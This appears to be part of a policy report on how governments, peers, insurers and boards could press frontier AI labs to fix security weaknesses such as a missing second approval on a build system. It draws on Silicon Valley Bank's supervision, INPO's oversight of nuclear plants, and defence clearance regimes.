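Suppose officials announce that one of six labs has broken a security commitment. If the public suspects all six equally, each lab bears a sixth of the $200 million loss, or about $33 million. With a 0.3 chance of detection, the guilty lab's expected loss is $10 million, half the cost of the repair. The lab therefore still has no financial reason to make the repair, and if the breach is detected and announced, the five labs that kept their promises also lose about $33 million each.

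Those five would have a strong reason to say publicly that they had passed, and once they all had, everyone would know who had failed. Officials could prevent this by making the labs promise not to discuss their results, but then the labs that passed could not defend themselves against suspicion, and they might well refuse to take part.

Totals have a similar weakness. If officials report that none of the six labs has a particular control, or that all six do, they have revealed the status of every lab. A count in between can identify a lab when it changes. For example, if the number of labs without a second approval on their build systems rises from two to three in the quarter when a new company joins the programme, readers will guess that the newcomer lacks one. An agency that supervises thousands of firms could withhold any figure based on only a few of them, but with six labs it would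 have to withhold almost every figure.

Having only six companies to study also makes it easier for a spy to combine the published verdicts with job advertisements, staff profiles and technical publications. If the government reports that a named lab has kept nine of its ten security commitments, the report alone does not show which one the lab failed to keep. But if the lab then advertises for engineers to redesign its approval process for software changes, a careful reader could work it out.

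### Disclosure about the build system

In the running example, the foreign intelligence service is already inside the lab's build system and knows that the second approval is missing. Publishing the fault could reveal to that intruder that officials had noticed something, giving it time to hide its traces or find another way in. It would also show other attackers, who may not know about the weakness, where to look.

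The table compares what officials might publish about the lab. It assumes an inspector has confirmed the missing control without relying on the secret source, because otherwise even a one-word verdict might be classified.

| What officials publish | What an intruder could learn | Pressure on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's name and the broken commitment | Where the weakness is | Strong, if customers and staff care |
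| The lab's name and the number of commitments it has not kept | That the lab has a weakness somewhere | Moderate, and easier for the lab to dismiss as a technicality |
| One of six labs has broken a commitment | Little at first, but the name may soon come out | Weak, unless the other labs clear themselves |
| Advice to every lab to require a second approval | That some labs may lack one | Almost none |
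| A full account after the repair | How the lab used to work | Potentially strong, but late |

Publishing each lab's number of unkept commitments on the same date every year would reveal less about current investigations than an announcement about one lab. The lab in the example would have time to find and remove the intruder before the next date. It would also know that its result would look worse than its competitors' if the second approval was still missing by then. Officials would still need the right to postpone a lab's entry when even the number would alert an intruder. They could publish how many entries they had postponed, though with six labs that figure might itself be a clue.

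Another drawback of a count, which Mabee and the New Hampshire consumer advocate identified in the electricity proposal, is that readers cannot judge how serious the failures are. A lab that has not kept one commitment may have left its build system open to spies or may have filed a training record late. A lab that disputes the result cannot easily defend itself without describing its security measures. Officials could tell readers more by grouping the commitments by importance and reporting the number missing in each group. With only ten commitments, though, a spy who learned that the missing one was among the most important three would have only those three to investigate.

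## Confidential supervision on the model of bank examination

With only six labs, even a grade or an industry total can reveal too much, so officials may have to apply most of their pressure in private. American bank supervisors already do this. They read a bank's internal reports throughout the year and send its directors confidential criticism. Since 1989 they have had to publish their formal orders, but much of their work happens before a case reaches that stage.

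Outsiders rarely learn how well confidential supervision works. An exception is Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which collapsed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, released much of the confidential file, along with a critical review of its own work.

### How examiners press a bank

A dedicated team of supervisors meets regularly with a large bank's managers and reads its internal risk reports, which the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring. The team also examines particular subjects in depth. In a "horizontal" examination, supervisors look at the same subject in several banks at once to compare them.

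Supervisors periodically grade each bank confidentially. Under the CAMELS system, they score it from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and overall. They grade a large bank's parent company separately.

When examiners find a fault, they write it up as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank must respond by a deadline. If the bank is slow to deal with an ordinary finding, examiners can reclassify the finding as urgent and take it to the board. A poor grade can also end the parent company's "well managed" status, which makes it harder for the company to buy other firms or enter new businesses. After that, supervisors can negotiate a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that stays secret. A public order comes last, so almost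 every layer of this enforcement pyramid is hidden from the public.

Bank examiners who disclose confidential examination material risk fines or jail, and the bank may not disclose it either, because it legally belongs to the Federal Reserve, as the Sun Journal explains. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for bank examination records.

### One finding at SVB

In the spring of 2022, federal and California examiners assessed how SVB's board oversaw risk. One of their three urgent findings concerned internal audit, the department that checks whether the bank's other controls work. The chief auditor's plans for 2020 and 2021 had included no audit of the bank's independent risk managers, despite signs that those managers were ineffective.

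The examiners discussed the finding with the board on 23 May and with management on 27 May. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and the state regulator sent the directors a ten-page letter on 31 May. It set out the evidence, the action required and a due date of 31 August, and the bank could appeal.

By that date, however, the auditors only had to assess the gaps in their work and plan how to close them. The repairs would follow on a timetable approved by the board. Examiners reviewed internal audit again in October, and in a letter of 27 December the Federal Reserve (2022) told the bank that internal audit was still "not fully effective". The examiners issued no new finding but listed more matters for the bank to add to its plan. The original finding was still open when SVB failed, more than nine months after the first letter.

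Examiners close a finding once they confirm that the bank has corrected the fault. In 2022, they closed one on SVB's internal loan reviews. During that examination, they checked 233 loans across 93 customer relationships, concentrating on loans the bank's own reviewers had assessed, and disagreed with one of the reviewers' conclusions. The Federal Reserve (2022) told SVB the result in November.

### Why secrecy can help

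Managers may speak more openly to supervisors if they expect their words to stay confidential. In 2022, an SVB director told supervisors that controls always lag growth, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. That is a damaging admission, but a single remark can't show how much frankness depends on confidentiality.

Secrecy also prevents panic. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise money. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after. A published downgrade could start a run like this at a bank whose problems could still be fixed, though it could also persuade managers to act while they have time. Labs have no depositors, and the nearest equivalent to a run would be intruders all targeting a lab with a known weakness.

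Private findings can also save time. An examiner can write one without first proving a case at a hearing, and the bank can begin repairs without admitting anything publicly. If the bank objects to a binding order, the agency has to go through formal proceedings to impose it.

### What gives a private demand its weight

A finding has little legal force by itself. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, has told firms that its findings "are not legally enforceable", but it considers firms' responses when rating them and planning future supervision. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of examiners' discretion, says such findings often work as "de facto mandates".

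Banks comply largely because supervisors can take stronger action if they don't. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026) lists the agencies' powers to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it by the day, or end its deposit insurance, which few banks could survive. The Federal Reserve says written findings help examiners build a case for enforcement if a bank does not fix its weaknesses.

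Daily fines are well suited to slow repairs. For some reckless practices, the statute allows up to $25,000 a day before adjustment for inflation, or about $9.1 million a year. In the earlier model, a lab saved about $2 million by delaying a $20 million repair for a year. A quarter of the maximum fine would outweigh that saving.

A bank also expects to need its supervisors' permission later, perhaps to buy a competitor. Under the rating system that applied to SVB, its parent company needed one of the top two grades in each of the three categories to count as well managed. Supervisors can therefore penalize poor controls without imposing a fine. Individual directors have their own reason to act, since the law firm Vorys points out that ignoring a written warning exposes them to lawsuits.

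### Slow escalation at SVB

Supervisors had all these powers over SVB and used few of them. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, and 12 of them were urgent.

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity 1 and everything else 2 |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on governance, risk management and audit |
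| August 2022 | Lowered the management and overall ratings to 3 and liquidity to 2; told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Issued the first finding on interest-rate modelling |
| 10 March 2023 | State regulators closed the bank while the memorandum was still a draft |

The August 2022 downgrade was the first since at least 2017. In late 2021, supervisors had considered rating the parent company's governance as deficient, but decided they lacked support for this so soon after another team had rated the company satisfactory. The satisfactory rating dated from a period in which SVB had tripled in size, while scheduled supervision hours had fallen by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020.

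Supervisors told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. They also needed agreement from several offices. They promised the memorandum "shortly" in a ratings letter that the Federal Reserve (2023) later released, but officials then spent more than seven months developing it, partly because they were considering whether upcoming examinations would add to it. The draft, California DFPI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), refers to weaknesses that supervisors had identified as early as 2020.

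At least 12 of the 31 findings concerned computer systems or information security, the areas closest to lab security. One urgent finding, listed as "vulnerability remediation", had been open for 33 months. In 2021, supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum on information technology, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. These faults show how long a bank can leave a private demand unmet, though they did not cause the collapse.

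The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that examiners had generally communicated their concerns as required. But the Federal Reserve's procedures often lacked measurable criteria for recommending enforcement, which may have contributed to the delay.

A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) instead argued that supervisors had been "plenty assertive", but about processes rather than the risks that destroyed the bank. The record partly supports this. Examiners noticed problems with interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. Escalating the other findings sooner might not have saved SVB. Supervisors of an AI lab could make the same mistake by pursuing dozens of minor faults without giving priority to a missing second approval.

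### What the released file revealed

Before the collapse, outsiders could read SVB's accounts but not its supervisory ratings or the examiners' findings. Afterward, the Federal Reserve published 25 supervisory documents because it judged that the public interest outweighed confidentiality. They include the letters to the board and a December 2022 memo that identified liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession.

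The review published with them also showed that in 2022, Federal Reserve staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the SVB team's "superior ability". Reviews after the 2008 financial crisis had already identified slow correction and a culture of consensus as problems, but according to the Federal Reserve, they were never formally completed and were shared mostly within the system. The inspector general examined 35 later bank failures and found that many examiners had spotted the main risks but acted too late.

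The Federal Reserve was reviewing itself, although the reviewers had not directly supervised SVB. They acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight. The law also requires the inspector general to investigate when a bank failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. The inspector general's report followed in September 2023 and estimated the cost at $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific. The Federal Reserve said the report's findings reinforced the earlier review.

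SVB's file became public because the bank failed. The files of banks that fixed their faults normally stay secret, so this case shows that confidential supervision can fail, but not how often it does.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since narrowed what examiners may put in a finding. In August 2026, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a joint rule that took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). A practice now counts as "unsafe or unsound" only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or is likely to harm them or endanger the insurance fund.

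The agencies had proposed a slightly lower standard for written findings, which would have required either harm that examiners could reasonably expect under foreseeable conditions or an actual breach of banking law. Examiners could still raise lesser concerns as suggestions, but could not treat them like findings. The agencies adopted the rule with some modifications.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). In November 2025, the Federal Reserve had also told examiners to change how they decide whether a bank has fixed a fault.

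Supporters told the agencies that a high share of findings concerned non-financial matters and employees were spending more and more time satisfying examiners. One supporter objected that findings had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision, one bank at a time. Others expected clearer standards to help banks appeal. The agencies cited Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to focus on material financial risks.

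Critics replied that weak procedures are often an early sign of losses, so examiners would now intervene too late. They also feared that banks would neglect controls to improve their financial results. The agencies answered that their experience did not support treating weak procedures as an early warning. SVB complicates both positions, because its examiners underrated an obvious financial risk but were right that its risk managers were not controlling it.

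A test based on the firm's own finances would work badly for AI labs, because a missing second approval might never qualify as a finding. Lab supervisors would also need to consider how a theft could harm the public.

The complaint about private rulemaking deserves more weight, because secret demands on labs could gradually become secret rules. The OCC published its manual on findings for the first time alongside the 2026 rule, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). Lab supervisors could likewise publish how they grade faults and when they escalate, and still keep each lab's results confidential.

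### Who could supervise the labs

CAISI, which already tests the labs' models, is the obvious candidate for supervisor, but it has no power to enter a lab uninvited, compel it to hand over records, fine it or order it to fix a problem. It also doesn't control any licence that a lab needs to stay in business.

CAISI could examine labs while its parent, the Commerce Department, kept in reserve the export-control power it used against Anthropic in June 2026. However, that power may be too drastic to use often, and a court might doubt that export controls apply to a missing approval step. Intelligence agencies could suggest what to examine, but a file they wrote would be harder to release later.

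An agreement could reproduce some features of bank supervision better than others.

| Bank supervision | Substitute in a lab agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous access | A right of entry and regular meetings with security staff | The lab can withdraw from the agreement |
| Confidential ratings | A private grade for each group of commitments | No permission depends on the grade |
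| Written findings | The same, with deadlines based on danger | No daily fines |
| Letters to the board | Delivery to every director | Directors may not understand the risk |
| Limits on expansion | A promise to pause certain releases while an urgent fault remains | The lab may dispute whether the promise applies |
| Public order | A short public notice agreed in advance | The notice does not compel a repair |

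Supervisors would also need many staff to make use of their access. SVB's supervisory team had 15 full-time employees in December 2022. Teams of that size at six labs would require 90 people who understood both security and AI development.

### Terms that could replace legal powers

Each deadline should be the date by which a security control must be working. SVB's auditors could meet their August deadline by producing an assessment and a plan, but a lab that did only that would be as exposed as before.

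Automatic escalation would address the delay that the SVB review describes, where supervisors needed several offices to agree before they could act. Under a lab agreement, an overdue finding could move to the next step unless a senior official signed a written extension with reasons. The GAO's report considers related triggers that would force action against a bank for unsafe practices before its capital runs low. But an examiner might hesitate to write a finding that could end in publicity. The agreement could reduce this problem by reserving automatic steps for urgent findings.

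AI lab supervisors could easily copy bank examiners' practice of notifying the board. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* gives examiners standard wording, partly to draw directors' attention to the matters that need it. Lab directors would similarly need to know the fault, the deadline and who was responsible, without having to understand the engineering.

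The parties should also agree in advance when the file will become public. A bank's collapse is public, but the theft of a model may leave no visible sign, so a rule that released files only after a failure might never apply. The agreement could require release three years after each examination, or sooner if officials confirm a theft. It should make the file the agency's property, as in banking, so that the lab cannot veto its release. Officials would need to keep classified intelligence in a separate file and remove details of any weakness that has not been fixed.

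Since a lab could still withdraw, the agreement should let officials announce its departure. The announcement would give an intruder little help.

### The build system under supervision

Officials could begin with a horizontal examination of all six labs' build systems, which would give them a reason to visit without revealing their secret source. Suppose the agreement then sets the following timetable.

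| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspector reports the missing control, and the head of security begins checking every change personally |
| 3 | The lab's managers and directors receive an urgent written finding |
| 30 | The second approval must be working |
| 31 | If it is not, the lab's private grade falls and the directors receive a second letter |
| 45 | The lab pauses new releases that depend on the build system |
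| 90 | Officials publish the lab's name and the number of overdue commitments |

The personal checks matter because an intruder is already inside. Even the three months that SVB had to respond to an urgent finding would be too long to leave the system unprotected. The lab could present the checks to its staff as preparation for a release to avoid alerting the intruder.

On day 30, the inspector would submit a harmless change without a second approval. If the system rejected it, and the lab's records showed that nobody had been bypassing the control, the inspector would close the finding. The public would learn nothing until the file was released three years later.

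If the change went through, the lab would have two weeks before the pause began. Delaying a product would probably cost the lab more than it saved by putting off the repair. A senior official could postpone the day-90 public notice if publishing it might help the intruder, but would have to record the reason in the file.

The lab might instead leave the agreement on day 44. Officials could announce that it had left, but they would lose their right to inspect the build system, and the Commerce Department would have to decide whether to use a power designed for exports.

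## Pressure from peers, boards and insurers

A lab that leaves its supervision agreement on day 44 loses little unless someone other than the government can penalize it for leaving. Its competitors, insurer or directors might be able to, and none of them would have to do so publicly. The American nuclear power industry has relied on this kind of pressure since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects its members' plants and keeps the results private.

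### Grades in a closed room

Utilities founded INPO nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book about the institute, Joseph Rees reports that officials remembered each nuclear company before the accident as an "island unto itself". Afterwards the companies knew that one badly run plant could ruin them all, and Rees argues that they united partly against the unsafe companies in their own ranks. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) cites Rees in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report on whether oil companies should copy the nuclear model.

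When the commission wrote, 26 utilities ran 66 nuclear sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that visit only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO paid its own staff industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise found in many government inspectorates. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $1.5 million per site.

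INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). It gives the grade privately to the company's chief executive, a practice that grew out of a 1983 workshop, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The other chief executives learn it too. At a conference each autumn, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

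INPO practised partial disclosure among its members, who saw one another's grades but not the detailed reports. The members were few, but they understood what a 4 meant and were hard to put off with excuses. Claims Journal (2010) reported that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations was mandatory. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told the journal, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." He said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

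If a company doesn't respond, INPO's procedure also allows it to go past the chief executive to the board of directors, and finally to suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, it had never suspended a member. Suspension would hurt mainly because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, requires its policyholders to belong to INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight. NEIL covers damage and lost power at policyholders' own plants. Its staff may read INPO's grades at INPO's office, and a plant with a good grade pays a lower premium. The policyholders own NEIL, so they also share the cost of one another's accidents.

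### Peach Bottom

The case that made INPO's reputation began with more than two years of failure. Most of the record comes from a twelve-page letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote in January 1988 to a committee of directors at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant. The company forwarded the letter to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's team found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining, and told the company's chief executive and chief operating officer. It reported a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers to confront poor work. The team came back early, in December 1985, and graded the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He found management so defensive at the follow-up meeting that he sent another letter. In April 1986 he travelled to Philadelphia to complain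 privately about a mistake with the reactor's control rods.

The regulator was also giving private warnings. In June 1986 the NRC's executive director for operations wrote to the chief executive to express his personal concern, and in November he and the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately. INPO had visited again in October and raised the grade slightly, to 4.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put one on each shift to make the control room more professional. The engineers found operators asleep or playing video games. They told Philadelphia Electric's management, and when that achieved nothing they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

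The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting that order, but Pate's chronology doesn't support this. He attributes the order to the reports of sleeping operators and says the engineers "blew the whistle". The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for almost fifteen months after receiving one, and its latest grade was a 4 when the NRC closed it. NEIL was entitled to INPO's reports on the company throughout this period, but Pate records no action by the insurer before the shutdown.

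INPO had more influence once the plant was idle. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five industry people to advise on recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly showing it to the panel. In August 1987, Pate told a board committee, at its invitation, that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. At a public meeting in September, the company told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble lay mostly at the plant, but the commissioners did not accept this explanation. INPO again gave Peach Bottom a grade of 5 that month.

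The company also refused to show INPO the material from its staff interviews about the sleeping operators. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and in December the company let an INPO manager read the material at its offices. There were seven inches of paper and no written analysis. One witness described a time when everybody in the control room was asleep.

In the January 1988 letter, Pate blamed headquarters. He wrote that operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, while nobody in the corporate organisation seemed to have been held accountable. He enclosed a copy for every director and asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but that senior management accepted full responsibility and was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear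 operations. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

A bad grade, private letters and personal visits did not make the company take the problem seriously. Neither did private warnings from the regulator, the NRC, which had the power to close the plant all along. The company took the problem seriously only when the NRC closed the plant, which cut off the company's income from it and made restarting it depend on official approval. Peer pressure then helped to decide who answered for the failure.

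### Whether labs would police one another

INPO depended on a shared fate, limited competition, similar technology and a strong regulator. Frontier labs meet these conditions unevenly.

Labs have some reason to fear one another's failures. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI agreed to limit its own forthcoming models, and the September accord applied equally to all companies, whether or not they had had a containment failure that summer. But a theft from one lab would not necessarily shut down the others, and no mutual insurer makes them share the losses.

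Competition weakens pressure from peers because a lab can gain from a rival's scandal. In the earlier model, a lab whose failure became public lost $200 million in business. If half of that went to its five competitors in equal shares, each would gain $20 million. A competitor would want the failure prevented only if it expected to lose more than that from the scandal. If the scandal had a one in ten chance of leading to binding rules for everyone, those rules would have to cost each lab more than $200 million. A utility had much less to gain from a neighbour's disgrace, since few customers could switch. INPO's members kept sharing safety information after some electricity markets became competitive, so rivalry doesn't make cooperation impossible. But they don't share data on costs or power marketing, and they agree not to use information from INPO for commercial advantage.

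Secrecy changes this calculation. If customers never learn of the failure, competitors gain nothing from it and can help without giving up an advantage. But each competitor would gain $20 million if the information leaked. An INPO for labs would therefore need strict limits on who heard the grades, and if one leaked, five chief executives would be natural suspects.

Protecting proprietary technology need not rule out peer inspection. The oil spill commission noted that American reactors used a small number of known designs, while oil companies feared that inspections would expose their proprietary methods. Labs guard their training methods just as closely, but a second approval for software changes is an ordinary control that inspectors can test without learning how the lab trains its models. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress in *The AI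 Security Landscape* (2026) that many of the important security controls for frontier AI, such as access controls and continuous monitoring, are basic to all cybersecurity. Visiting engineers from a competitor would still learn where the lab was weak. A lab might therefore accept permanent inspectors, or peers on loan from banks and other firms that don't build frontier models, more readily than staff from its closest rival.

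The last condition is the hardest to meet, because CAISI cannot close a lab the way the NRC closed Peach Bottom, and the Commerce Department's export controls were not designed for this purpose. Labs could build everything else that INPO has and still face the problem it had in 1986, when it accurately gave a company a bad grade and the company ignored it.

One advantage a private club has over government inspectors is that its findings, like those of a lab's own audits, would not normally be classified. If the peers found that the second approval was missing, they could discuss it with uncleared managers and directors. The peers would not know about the spies, but officials could suggest that they focus that year's visits on build systems.

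### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is the closest thing the labs have to such a club. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed the White House accord but is not a member. By contrast, every company operating an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO since INPO was founded.

All six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information through a private channel about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The Forum also publishes guidance on good practice and has put more than $10 million into research on AI security and testing. Meserole describes no inspections, grades or penalties for members. If OpenAI found that intruders were attacking build systems, it could warn the others through the channel, but it would not learn there whether Google had acted on the warning. The Forum also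 would not question a member that kept quiet about a security control it lacked.

The Forum has a policy against lobbying, which would help if it started grading its members. The oil spill commission thought the American Petroleum Institute was unsuitable for policing safety because it had long lobbied against stricter rules. Even so, in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch and colleagues rate industry certification "medium-low" both for the security it would achieve and for the likelihood that firms would comply, since demanding standards would discourage companies from joining. But they think developers who helped write the rules might take them more seriously.

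Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, limits how far the Forum could go. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The 2015 information-sharing Act gives some antitrust protection to companies that exchange threat indicators, for as long as it remains in force. That protection is less likely to cover grading a rival, and even less likely to cover persuading one to hold back a product. INPO's president told the oil spill commission that INPO had persuaded utilities to close plants or delay opening them during its first fifteen years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. If five labs persuaded a sixth to postpone a model, customers might suspect them of removing a competing product. It would be safer for the club's staff to give the grade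 and for the government to enforce any pause, under an agreement each lab had signed separately.

### What an insurer would need to know

The nuclear insurer NEIL could price risk because it could read INPO's findings. INPO still counts NEIL as part of "the fabric of how the industry works", in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. An insurer of frontier labs would have very little comparable information for pricing risk.

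An insurer could not learn much from past claims. If each of six labs had a 5 percent chance of a serious theft every year, the insurer would expect three thefts in ten years. At 10 percent it would expect six. A difference of that size could be due to chance, and an unnoticed theft would produce no claim. The insurer would therefore have to base its prices on inspections and would need to see the results. The NEIL arrangement, in which staff may consult the grades but not take copies, would suit a lab's security file fairly well. If the file contained classified intelligence, the insurer's staff would also need clearances.

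An insurer without this information could make matters worse. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of a $100 million loss gave the lab a $5 million incentive to fix the fault. If an insurer covered the loss without knowing about the fault, the lab would lose most of that incentive. If the insurer did know, it could charge about $5 million more, adding the expected loss to this year's budget. That would help where managers had ignored the risk because they were careless or expected to leave before anything happened.

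Even a well-informed insurer would charge only for losses it might have to pay. The premium would not reflect the harm a theft does to everyone else unless the law made the lab liable for it. A very large company might also choose to bear its own losses instead of buying insurance. NEIL had more leverage over nuclear utilities because they needed its coverage, and it could require them to be INPO members to get it.

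### Directors who cannot see the evidence

Unlike competitors and insurers, directors can replace a chief executive. Philadelphia Electric's chief executive also chaired its board, so for more than two years INPO's warnings went to the person the directors most needed to question. Pate's chronology mentions no contact between INPO and the other directors until August 1987, five months after the shutdown.

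The letter also shows why directors need to hear directly from inspectors. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consulting firm had found that the problems were unique to the plant. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems originated in the corporate organisation, and that he had made this clear to management weeks before. Pate did not accuse either man of dishonesty, but he thought senior management was unable or unwilling to face the problem. Either way, a board relying on management's summaries would have been misled.

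The accord's board committees could give lab directors a similar direct line if the companies extended the committees' work from model behaviour to protection against spies. However, some directors will probably lack clearances, and a cleared director who has read the intelligence about the build system is not allowed to share it with them.

The board can still order an unclassified audit of the build system, with a report that every director could read. The cleared director could propose reviewing several systems at once to avoid hinting at the intelligence. Directors can budget $20 million for a second approval step without knowing about any spy, because the control is worth having anyway. They can also set a deadline for it and ask the head of security to confirm in writing that it works.

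Dismissing an executive is harder. An executive who loses a job over evidence that most of the board has never seen may sue, and directors who voted on a colleague's word would struggle to defend the decision. The audit would help here too, because the board could dismiss an executive for ignoring a written, unclassified finding that every director can read.

### The objection that clubs protect their members

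Inspectors may be too lenient when the industry they inspect pays them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has made this complaint about INPO's funding, and has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants without enough rigour. In 2002 INPO reported serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant and blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, which its visits were meant to catch. With only six labs, the temptation to be lenient would be greater, because each lab would know that the company it criticised this year might inspect it next year.

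Other voluntary schemes have done worse. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later the commission's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

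INPO's defenders can point to Pate's letter, which is far harsher than a body set on protecting its members would have written, and to the plants that companies closed at its request. They also cite the industry's record. The typical plant ran at 63 percent of its capacity in the early 1980s and at more than 91 percent by 2007, while workers' collective radiation dose fell to a seventh of its earlier level. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every operator was a member, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC was supervising the same plants throughout. INPO says that it has raised its standards over the years while the number of plants graded 1 or 2 has stayed about the same, but the public cannot check this because the grades are secret.

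INPO appears to have been candid with its members but slow to tell anyone else. Even in January 1988, Pate asked Philadelphia Electric to pass his letter to the NRC instead of sending it himself. By 2011, according to the oil spill commission, INPO was notifying the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. A club of labs could adopt that rule from the start and report any urgent finding still open after thirty days to the supervising agency, whether or not the lab consented. Some labs might refuse to join on those terms. Without the rule, though, a lab that did not require a second approval on its build system could get bad grades for years, as Peach Bottom did, and only its competitors would know.

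## Clearances, contracts and intelligence access as sanctions

The government is also a customer of the labs and supplies things they cannot buy elsewhere. It awards classified contracts, decides which companies may hold classified information, and warns some of them about foreign spies. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing, in which friendly specialists try to break into a company's systems, and to the vetting programmes agencies use to screen staff.

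Officials can grant or withhold most of these benefits without an announcement. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reports that the full text of Google's and OpenAI's classified agreements with the Defense Department is not public. If one of these agreements required a second approval on the lab's build system, outsiders would not know, and they might never learn that the lab had lost its next contract for breaking that requirement.

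### How officials oversee cleared contractors

A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants these clearances and then checks how the company protects classified information. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that DCSA vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. A lab that lost its clearance could therefore wait a long time to get it back.

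DCSA's oversight works much like the enforcement pyramid. Its staff review and rate a contractor's security, and require a plan to correct serious weaknesses. If the contractor doesn't follow through, DCSA can invalidate its facility clearance, which generally stops the company from taking on new classified work until it has fixed the problems. Revoking the clearance ends the company's classified work.

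| Step | Who normally learns of it | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The firm and DCSA | Staff time |
| Poor rating | Also the agencies that buy its classified work | A worse standing with those customers |
| Corrective plan | The same | The cost of the repairs |
| Invalidation | The same, and rivals who notice that it has stopped bidding | New classified contracts, until it makes the repairs |
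| Revocation | Hard to hide once contracts end | All classified work, and fresh vetting if it wants to return |

Officials seldom use the severe steps. In case studies of American security regimes, including this one, Mitch and colleagues found that most regimes reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilfully negligent violations and otherwise let firms correct their faults. The threat of severe steps may be enough to make firms comply, or officials may be reluctant to take them, like the Australian regulators who had enormous powers but almost never used them.

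The larger problem for a frontier lab is that DCSA's job is to protect classified information, and most of a lab's valuable secrets are proprietary, not classified. A lab could guard its classified rooms perfectly and still let a single engineer change the build system for its commercial models. DCSA would have a reason to look at that system only if the lab also used it for classified work.

### Authorization for federal use

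One of the compliance regimes that Mitch and colleagues designed for RAND, an American research organisation, would cover more of the lab. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Federal procurement rules would require every AI system that agencies buy to come from an authorized developer.

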